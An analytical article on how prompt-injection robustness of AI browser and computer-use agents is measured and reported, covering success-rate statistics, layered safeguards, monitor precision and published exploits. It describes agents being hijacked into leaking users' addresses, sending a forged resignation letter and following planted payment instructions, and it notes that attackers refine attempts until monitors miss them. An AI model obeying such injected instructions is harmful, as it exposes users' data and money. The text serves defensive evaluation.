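Testers who make several attempts at each attack can report the attack success rate as a percentage of attempts or of scenarios. In May 2026, Anthropic published both rates for a test of its model Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent without safeguards. The attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios. The robustness score would be 68.5% by attempts and 37.2% by scenarios.

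### Attempts and scenarios

For this test, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who developed attacks in complex web environments. The company kept 129 of these environments out of training and made 10 attempts in each. A program inside the environment checked whether each attack had worked. The results for Opus 4.8 with step-by-step thinking were:

| Configuration | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
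|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 31.5% | 62.8% (81 of 129) |
| With safeguards | 0.5% | 3.9% (5 of 129) |

The technology news site VentureBeat put the 31% in a headline about a hijacked browser agent. The figure is the average success rate per attempt in an environment where every attempt was an attack, not the share of browsing sessions or web pages that would lead to a hijack. The scenario figure is the share of situations in which at least one of an attacker's ten tries worked.

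If a tester makes one attempt per scenario, the success rate per attempt equals the share of scenarios with at least one success. More attempts can raise that share but not lower it, so it means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

Testers also have to decide which attempts to count. Anthropic excluded injections the model never viewed, which would otherwise have counted as resisted attacks.

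In a live competition, the participants' behavior also affects the rate. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest with 12 scenarios, in which each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model. Anthropic reported successes as a share of all submitted attempts, so a participant who found a working attack on the 20th try added 1 success and 19 failures.

### Twenty encounters at 5%

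A user may want to know the chance that an agent will be hijacked at least once over many encounters with injected instructions. Let p be the chance that one encounter leads to a hijack. The agent withstands that encounter with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the others, the agent withstands all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

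chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 5% rate and 20 encounters, this gives 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. An agent with a robustness score of 95% would more likely than not obey at least one of the 20 instructions. Lower rates also add up:

| Rate per encounter | 1 encounter | 20 encounters | 200 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

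In discussing its earlier browser results, Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". The table supports this for an agent that encounters many injections, but an encounter here means a page that contains an injection, and most pages don't.

### Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts

The formula depends on independence, which Anthropic's results for an attacker with many tries make it possible to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the windows and buttons a person would use. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks over up to 200 attempts. With extended thinking, the results were:

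| Configuration | One attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Without safeguards, all 200 attempts failed in more than a fifth of the scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the chance of 200 failures in a scenario would be 0.822²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷, and practically every scenario would have had at least one success.

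The scenarios must therefore have differed in difficulty. Suppose, for example, that 78.6% were vulnerable and the rest were immune. Attempts in the vulnerable scenarios would then have to succeed 17.8 ÷ 78.6 ≈ 22.6% of the time to produce the overall rate of 17.8%. After 200 attempts, nearly every vulnerable scenario would have at least one success and the immune ones would have none, which matches both published figures.

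Other mixtures fit just as well. Anthropic doesn't give the number of scenarios in this card, but all its 200-attempt results for the graphical interface are multiples of one-fourteenth, and its later cards describe 14 scenarios. The 78.6% would then be 11 of 14. Perhaps two scenarios failed every time, nine failed on about 5.5% of attempts, and three never failed. This would also give 17.8% for an average attempt and 78.6% after 200. The mixtures differ in between:

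| Attempts per scenario | Same 17.8% everywhere | 11 equally vulnerable, 3 immune | 2 always fail, 9 fail 5.5% of the time, 3 immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 73% | 42% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 79% | 79% |

An attacker with ten tries would succeed in 73% of the scenarios under one mixture and 42% under the other. The published results at 1 and 200 attempts are consistent with both mixtures, but results at 10 attempts or a count of successes for each scenario could distinguish them.

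When some scenarios are easier to attack than others, using the average success rate in the formula overstates the share of scenarios that eventually fail under repeated attempts. This is true however the difficulty varies, because extra successes in an easy scenario don't add to the count. An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, since later attempts work better. In the Opus 4.6 results, the differences between scenarios clearly outweighed any learning.

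The 17.8% in the "one attempt" column is probably an average over many attempts, because one try in each of the 14 scenarios would give 14.3% or 21.4% at the closest. Anthropic later relabeled the equivalent figures for Opus 4.8 as shares of all attempts, which supports this reading. If Shade learned from earlier attempts, its first attempt would have succeeded less than 17.8% of the time.

Average attack success rates per attempt can also differ even when the results after 200 attempts are the same. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model in the same test, succeeded on 41.8% of attempts with extended thinking and 19.0% without. In both cases, 92.9% of scenarios had at least one successful attack within 200 attempts. Turning extended thinking off would have helped against an attacker with one attempt, but apparently not against one with 200.

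With safeguards, at least one of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 worked in 57.1% of scenarios, while about 90% of the individual attempts failed. VentureBeat described these results as persistent attackers breaching the defenses more than half the time, which makes 57.1% sound like the chance that a single attempt works.

### One stubborn attacker or many different pages

Repeated attempts may come from one attacker who rewrites the delivery calculator on a kettle page until the attack works, or from 20 unrelated injections that a user's agent meets on 20 sites. Some situations are harder to attack than others, and the attacker on the kettle page may have chosen one in which the agent never fails, so more attempts wouldn't help. An agent that visits many sites meets a mix of situations, so these differences don't limit its total risk in the same way.

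If each new encounter were a random draw from Anthropic's scenarios, the chance of a hijack would be 17.8% every time, whichever mixture was correct. The original formula would apply, and 20 encounters would give a 98% chance of at least one hijack. That is higher than the 78.6% for 200 attempts at a single randomly chosen scenario, because 20 random draws are very unlikely to all be immune scenarios.

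Real use falls somewhere between these cases. Someone who uses an agent only to compare prices will mostly see similar pages, and their risk may be above or below the average. Someone who uses it for email, shopping and travel will encounter a wider range of situations, and is more likely to reach one where the agent is weak.

A Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic adopted in mid-2026 shows the same departure from simple independence with fewer attempts. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 1 and 15 attempts:

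| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, reported | 15 attempts, if independent with the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

For Sol, the formula gives nearly twice the reported figure. A reader who knew only the 3.1% rate could badly misjudge how the model fares against an attacker with 15 tries. The comparison between companies is less certain, since Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.

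### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic reports results separately for each "surface", its term for the kind of environment an agent works in. In the Opus 4.6 tests, Shade failed in every coding scenario, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards, but succeeded in 78.6% of the graphical interface scenarios. VentureBeat described this as the result of an attacker moving "that same attack" from one surface to the other.

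The coding and computer use tests used different attacks. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had already reached a 0% attack success rate on an earlier version of the graphical interface test, so Anthropic had Gray Swan supply a stronger attacker. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% with extended thinking. Without extended thinking, at least one attack worked in 1 of 14 scenarios (7.14%). Much of the difference between the coding and computer use results may therefore have come from the stronger attacker.

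By May, Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker for coding too, and the gap had nearly disappeared. With thinking and no safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed at least once in 57.5% of coding scenarios and 50.0% of computer-use scenarios. The Opus 5 card repeats these results as counts, with results for the newer model on the same tests:

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios | Opus 5: attempts | Opus 5: scenarios |
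|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The figures above are all for models with thinking and without safeguards. With probes, which screen what the agent reads for injections, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded in 4 coding scenarios and 1 computer-use scenario. In the browser test, Anthropic used a stronger combination of safeguards called auto mode. With auto mode, no attack worked against Opus 5, and one attempt out of 1,290 worked against Opus 4.8.

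The browser rows shouldn't be compared with the other two, because the browser attacker had 10 attempts instead of 200 and used attacks written by people. They also can't be compared with Opus 4.6's browser results, because Anthropic has since changed the attacks and the environments. In the earlier test, at least one of 10 attempts succeeded in 2.06% of 389 scenarios, and 0.29% of all attempts worked. Opus 4.8 also scored close to zero on that test before Anthropic replaced it, so the difference between 2.06% and 62.8% doesn't mean that the newer model is 30 times as vulnerable.

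### What an average leaves out

Opus 5's failure rates per attempt were almost identical for coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%), and the attacker had 200 tries per scenario in both. But the failures were distributed very differently.

In computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The attacks therefore succeeded in 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario and in none of the attempts in the other 13 scenarios. If every scenario had shared the average rate, about two-thirds of them would have had at least one successful attack in 200 attempts. In coding, roughly 45 successes among 8,000 attempts came from 13 scenarios.

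The computer-use failures point to one situation that a developer can examine and fix. The coding failures are rare in any one scenario, but an attacker who keeps trying could expect to succeed in about a third of the scenarios.

The browser test shows a similar contrast between models. Without safeguards and with thinking, attacks worked at least once in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 9 against Claude Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be chance. The success rate per attempt differed more, at 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Within the scenarios where attacks worked at least once, more than 40% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with about 12 of 90 (13%) against Sonnet 5. An attacker who has found a weak spot would therefore usually need more tries to exploit it again in Sonnet 5 than in Opus 5.

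As an extreme case, suppose an agent always obeys the instructions in 5 of 100 scenarios and never obeys those in the other 95. Its robustness score is 95%, the same as for an agent that fails 5% of the time in every scenario. If one of the five is the delivery calculator on the kettle page, every agent that opens that page will give away its user's address. Users couldn't learn this from the score, and running the whole test again wouldn't reveal it because the score would be the same.

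### How much chance there is in a score

Even if a test set perfectly represented the attacks a developer cares about, a small one could give a misleading result by luck. A confidence interval shows how large this effect might be. The Wilson interval works well for small tests and for rates close to zero:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of independent cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

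OpenAI's 23% for Operator corresponds to about 7 failures in 31 scenarios. With p = 7/31 and n = 31, the interval runs from about 11% to 40%. The equivalent robustness score is 77%, but the true score could be anywhere from about 60% to 89%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for OpenAI's choice of scenarios in which older versions had failed.

Chance has a larger effect on Anthropic's computer-use results because they cover only 14 scenarios. Opus 4.6 failed in 11 of them without safeguards, which gives an interval of about 52% to 92% for the failure rate, and in 8 with safeguards, which gives about 33% to 79%. For Opus 4.8, the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% without safeguards to 57.1% with them. Anthropic attributes the increase to one scenario, in which no attempts succeeded without safeguards and 1 of 200 succeeded with them. Over the same runs,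 safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.14% to 5.11%.

A result of zero failures also has a confidence interval. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% would get through 100 independent cases without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 100 cases without a failure is therefore about 3%, and after n such cases it is about 3 ÷ n.

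This applies to the best result in the Opus 5 card, which was no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode. The upper bound is still about 2.3%, so even among similar scenarios, there might be a few in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the result of no successful attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, was more careful about the same card. He wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

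When results within a scenario tend to agree, the number of scenarios (129) is a safer choice for n than the number of attempts (1,290). Using the attempts would lower the upper bound to about 0.2%, but this assumes that ten attempts in one environment are as informative as one attempt in each of ten environments. Attempts in the same environment are less informative because they share a user task, a page layout and an attacker's goal.

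The same problem affects larger samples. For its earlier browser test, Anthropic made up to 100 attempts per environment and reported about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result. Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards had an attack success rate of 1.4%. If 3,000 attempts had been independent, the confidence interval would be narrow, about 1.0% to 1.9%. But that many attempts could come from as few as 30 environments, and all of the roughly 42 successes could have come from one of them. A different set of 30 environments might have given a rate close to zero or several times higher.

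### From a test set to ordinary visits

Every scenario in these tests contains an attack, while most web pages don't. To estimate how many visits end in a hijack, one also needs to know how often an agent meets an injection:

share of visits that end in a hijack = share of visits with an injection × attack success rate for those injections

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in 10,000 has an injection aimed at agents, and that an agent obeys 5% of them. One visit in 200,000 would then end in a hijack. If the agent opened 50 pages a day, its user would have about a 9% chance of at least one hijack in a year. A company with a million such users would see about 250 hijacks a day, even though the risk to each user is small.

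The share of pages with an injection matters as much as the success rate, and a robustness test doesn't measure it. Chen and colleagues' collection of 30,552 distinct injections shows that a deployed browser agent encounters injections. To turn that count into a share of visits, a reader would also need to know how many pages the agent opened and how often each injection appeared.

Anthropic also expected lower success rates in real deployments than in its graphical interface test, where the agent could always find the injection and the scenarios were simple. The Opus 5 card adds that the attacker could practice on the exact test scenarios and make many attempts. Anthropic argues that a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the deployment and risks detection with each attempt.

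These are good reasons to think that 78.6% overstates the danger of an ordinary visit. They are weaker when the agent is a public product, because an attacker can practice on it. Anthropic also notes that one injection on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. Hijacks would then come in bursts, and a yearly average would describe neither the bursts nor the quiet periods well. If someone put a working instruction in the reviews of a popular kettle, for example, thousands of agents might obey it in one afternoon, after months in which almost none had met an attack.

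### What a headline percentage needs beside it

To interpret a headline figure, readers need to know what counts as a successful attack and what unit the tester divided by. If the unit is a scenario, they also need to know how many attempts were made in each one and whether the attacker saw the results before trying again. The report should give the total number of scenarios and attempts, and ideally the number of successful attacks in each scenario, which would show whether a few scenarios account for most of them. Readers also need to know where the attacks came from and which safeguards were on.

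Many published results lack several of these. VentureBeat noted in February 2026 that Google, in its model card for Gemini 3, claimed the model resisted prompt injection better than earlier models but gave no absolute rates by surface. Readers can't calculate the chance of compromise from a relative improvement alone, because a halved failure rate could have fallen from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%.

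Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in the browser with attacks that professional red-teamers had written against an older model, Opus 4.7. It ran them 10 times in each of 129 environments, with thinking and without safeguards. The agent completed the attacker's goal in 31.5% of the attempts in which it viewed the injection, and at least once in 81 environments. The published results don't give the number of successes in each of those 81.

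Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for OpenAI's 95% score for ChatGPT agent's visual browser, because the company didn't publish how many scenarios it used or how many attempts it made in each. If the score came from 19 successes in 20 independent scenarios, the 95% confidence interval would run from 76% to 99%. If it came from 950 in 1,000, the interval would run from 93% to 96%.

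## From the model's score to the security of a product

The 95% score describes ChatGPT agent's model alone. The product also limited what the agent could reach, paused for the user's approval, and ran software that looked for injections. An attack that gets past the model can still fail at one of these layers, so a model-level score can understate the product's security. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, cut successful browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%.

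OpenAI published no such comparison for ChatGPT agent. It did test some layers separately, in most detail for Operator.

### Four layers around the model

Operator had a monitor, a separate model that checked the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible injection. On the kettle pages, it would probably catch the instruction in a review for AI agents to sign up for a newsletter. It could more easily miss the instruction in a product description to rank that shop first, because it reads much like ordinary sales copy. ChatGPT agent had several monitors and filters. OpenAI said it could update them quickly when it learned of new attacks, but didn't publish how many attacks the monitors and filters caught.

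Both agents also asked the user to confirm certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test with 607 tasks, Operator asked in an average of 92% of the cases that required confirmation. OpenAI reported 91% for ChatGPT agent but called this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, presumably confirmations the test missed. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as those on a shared document.

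OpenAI measured these rates to test how well confirmations limit the agent's own mistakes, and the rates may be lower during an attack. The model itself learned when to ask for confirmation, so text that misleads it about the task may also stop it from asking.

The user then has to notice what is wrong. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher's account of attacking that agent, describes most of the full-screen warnings as generic, so it was unclear what text had caused them. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalog hosted by MIT, the agent could sometimes go ahead if the user didn't answer its request for feedback, but it needed the user's input for actions like checking out a shopping cart. Confirmations don't help at the second kettle shop, because recommending the wrong shop doesn't need approval.

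OpenAI required users to supervise the agent on sensitive sites. Its "Watch Mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, this mode turned on when the visual browser was logged in to an account such as email or banking, and stayed on for the rest of the task. An attentive user could stop an agent that opened the wrong message. But a kettle shop probably wouldn't count as sensitive, so the user might not be watching when the agent filled in the fake delivery calculator.

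Limits on an agent's access work even if nobody recognizes an attack. If the agent isn't logged in to the user's email, an attacker can't make it fetch bank statements from there. At launch, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent's terminal, a tool for running code, to downloading images, certain datasets and related information, which made it harder to send data out that way. It also turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't steal data from it. But each limit blocks only one way to steal data. The agent could still use the browser to type the kettle buyer's address, which was already in the conversation, into a form. Limits also make an agent less useful, and OpenAI said it might revisit both restrictions.

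In Operator's test of 31 scenarios, the model failed 23% of the time, but OpenAI judged only one of the successful attacks to be of real concern. The monitor caught that attack, and OpenAI adds that Watch Mode covered it too, so the whole product had no serious failures. Most of the drop from 23% to zero came from OpenAI's manual review, which changed what counted as a failure, and the monitor and Watch Mode account for only one case.

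### When failure rates can be multiplied

It is tempting to estimate a product's security by multiplying the failure rates of its layers:

chance that an attack succeeds = chance that the model obeys × chance that the monitor misses it × chance that no confirmation appears

ChatGPT agent's model followed the instructions in 33% of the attacks that tried to make it fetch and send private data. If a monitor missed 1% of attacks and confirmations failed to appear 9% of the time, about 0.03% of these attacks would succeed against the product (0.33 × 0.01 × 0.09).

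This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so that the monitor is no more likely to miss an attack that fools the model than one that doesn't. Otherwise, the second factor has to be the monitor's miss rate on attacks the model obeys, and the third the confirmation failure rate on attacks that get past both the model and the monitor.

Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks, of which the model obeys 30 and the monitor misses 10. Multiplying the rates gives 3 attacks that get past both, but the actual number depends on which 10 the monitor misses:

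| Attacks the monitor misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 3 that the model obeys and 7 that it resists | 3 |
| 10 that the model obeys | 10 |
| 10 that the model resists | 0 |

Different layers probably miss some of the same attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that many of Operator's layers rely on machine learning models, so a request that looks routine could fool several at once. Developers may also have trained or adjusted the layers using the same known attacks. An attacker who can test the whole product will keep the attacks that get through every layer, which creates overlap even if there was little before.

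Access limits are more likely than the other layers to fail independently, because the wording of an attack doesn't affect them. Testers can avoid assuming that the other layers fail independently by attacking the complete product and recording which layer stopped each attack.

### Operator's monitor when attacks are rare

A monitor can also be hard to judge from its own scores. OpenAI reported two measures for Operator's:

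recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

precision = attacks flagged ÷ everything flagged

The test used 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. The monitor missed one, a borderline case that didn't work on Operator, so its recall was about 99%. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to nearly 100%. Precision was 90%, which implies about 8 false alarms alongside the 76 correct ones. OpenAI also ran the monitor on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, and it flagged 46 (0.34%).

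The 90% doesn't mean that nine out of ten warnings would be real when people used Operator. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and a test built around attacks contains far more of them than ordinary browsing does. Let p be the share of screens with an attack, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

With r = 99% and f = 0.34%, a million screens would produce roughly these results:

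| Screens with an attack | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 3,320 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 3,360 | 3% |

For 90% of alarms to be real, about one screen in 34 would have to contain an attack.

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Operator's monitor flagged about one harmless screen in 300, which is far less disruptive than the retrained pop-up detector, which flagged three-quarters of harmless pop-ups. On a task with 50 screens, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 15% if the alarms were independent. The greater danger is that users who see 34 false warnings for every real one will learn to dismiss them. The monitor would then protect people less than its recall suggests. OpenAI didn't report how users responded to the warnings.

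Recall can also fall quickly. OpenAI's monitor caught 79% of the attacks in a test before the company updated it for newly discovered attacks, which raised recall to 99% in a day. If the test also included older attacks that the monitor already recognized, the monitor must have missed more than 21% of the new ones. An advantage of a separate monitor is that OpenAI could update it quickly, without retraining the agent. But somebody has to find a new attack before the company can respond to it.

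Willison, who writes about prompt injection on his blog, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. His argument is strong when an attacker can keep trying. In the BrowseSafe-Adapt test, a detector blocked about 95% of the original attack pages, yet attackers with 64 attempts still succeeded on 84% of tasks. But a filter that catches 99% of attacks is still useful against instructions left on a page for any passing agent by someone who hasn't tested them against the filter, because it prevents most of the harm they would do.

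### OpenAI's attacks on Atlas

Testing the layers together can reveal failures that don't show up in separate scores. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find attacks on its browser agent. It worked much like GPT-Red and had an advantage over outside attackers because it could read the agent's full reasoning after each try.

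The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies hadn't appeared in human red teaming or outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead.

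OpenAI responded by giving all Atlas users a newly trained model and strengthening the safeguards around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated agent recognizes the planted email and asks the user what to do. That shows OpenAI fixed this attack, but the company gave no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became overall.

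OpenAI said it was discovering new attack strategies internally before they appeared "in the wild". Outsiders can't easily check this, since an attack that nobody has reported may still be in use. The company also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep reducing the risk. Google's view is similar. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that prompt injection isn't a technical problem that one solves and moves on from.

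The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams, because scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that users can't fix. This is a fair point about responsibility, especially since some of OpenAI's advice asks users to protect themselves by keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, checking confirmation requests carefully, and giving specific instructions instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed". A user who follows this advice may be much safer than one who doesn't, even though both use a product with the same robustness score.

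### What a published exploit proves

Independent researchers have also attacked complete products. Embrace The Red got Operator to copy private details, such as a home address and phone number, from a site where the user was logged in and pass them to an outside page. The attack avoided the actions that usually led to a confirmation. Attempts to make Operator change account information generally failed because a confirmation appeared first. One change did go through, but the researcher couldn't repeat it.

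The monitor caught some of these attempts. The researcher refined the attack, tried again a few days later and often succeeded. The demonstrations kept working for about two weeks after he reported them to OpenAI, then stopped.

Perplexity's Comet had similar problems. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before launching the browser. The auditors demonstrated four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account.

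Chaikin and Sahib later disclosed an injection vulnerability in Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. A summary of the disclosure on the site Swipe Insight gives the dates. Brave reported the vulnerability on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. The problem seemed to be gone by August 13, but tests after Brave published its findings on August 20 showed that some of it remained. That October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed that Comet could also be attacked through screenshots.

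Brave has a commercial reason to look for flaws in Comet, but the audit that Perplexity paid for also found that injections could get through.

Each of these demonstrations proves that an attack could succeed against a particular version of a product, which is enough to refute a claim that the product always stops such attacks. The demonstrations don't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers choose the site and the user's request, and they publish the attacks that work. A recording of one success could come from an attack that works every time or from one that works once in a hundred attempts. Similarly, a fix shows that one attack stopped working, but not how many others still work.

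### Injections on the public web

To learn how often agents encounter attacks, researchers have to look for injections on the web pages that agents browse. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. The company searched for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and had people check the results. Many matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

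The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to get AI systems to promote a business, and instructions to keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but most of these were crude, and some looked like experiments. The number in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

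In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth researcher (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000 of the addresses searched. If Operator encountered attacks at that rate, only about one in 420 of its monitor's alarms would be real.

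Pages from two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them output random numbers. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or system prompts. About 87% were invisible to a person viewing the page, and many of those would also be invisible to an agent that works from screenshots.

They then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page was given as plain text and 0.2% when it was given as the server's raw response, although the raw version was often too long for the models to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. A monitor that only warns the model about an attack may therefore fail to stop it.

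Taken together, the two rates give a rough estimate of how often an agent would follow an injection:

1 ÷ 124,000 × 1.6% ≈ 1 in 8 million pages

If a million users' agents each opened 50 pages a day, there would be about six cases a day in total, most of them harmless, compared with 250 under the invented rates used earlier. But summarizing a page is a much simpler task than browsing, and an archive doesn't collect pages in proportion to how often people visit them. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the most popular sites in general, but higher rates for some topics, including shopping and job listings, even on well-known sites.

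The searches also missed an unknown number of attacks. Both relied on known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, so they were bound to find mostly crude attacks and miss ones like a fake delivery calculator, which contains no such phrase. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they couldn't detect instructions in images, unfamiliar wordings, or pages that show an injection only to AI agents. The larger BrowseSafe++ collection, which came from a single deployed browser agent, also suggests that more attacks exist than these searches found.

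Few observed attacks could therefore mean that few people are attacking, or that researchers are failing to detect the attacks. The AI Agent Index lists "None found" under known incidents involving ChatGPT agent, which is ambiguous in the same way. Under outside testing, it lists only biological safety work, although OpenAI reported that several cybersecurity organizations had attacked the agent with prompt injections. If the index missed these publicly reported tests, it could easily miss unreported incidents.

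Even an accurate count would describe only current attackers, who may change their methods as agents become more useful targets. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares Google's report with one from Forcepoint, a security company. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found payment instructions written for agents that can spend money. It also found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organized tools. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler, another security company, had found hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

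Forcepoint points out that the damage depends on what an agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only summarize a page can't carry out a payment instruction, but one with access to the user's money might. Public web searches also can't reach private inboxes, where an attacker can choose the victim. OpenAI's automated attacker planted its email in an inbox, and that email led to the resignation letter.
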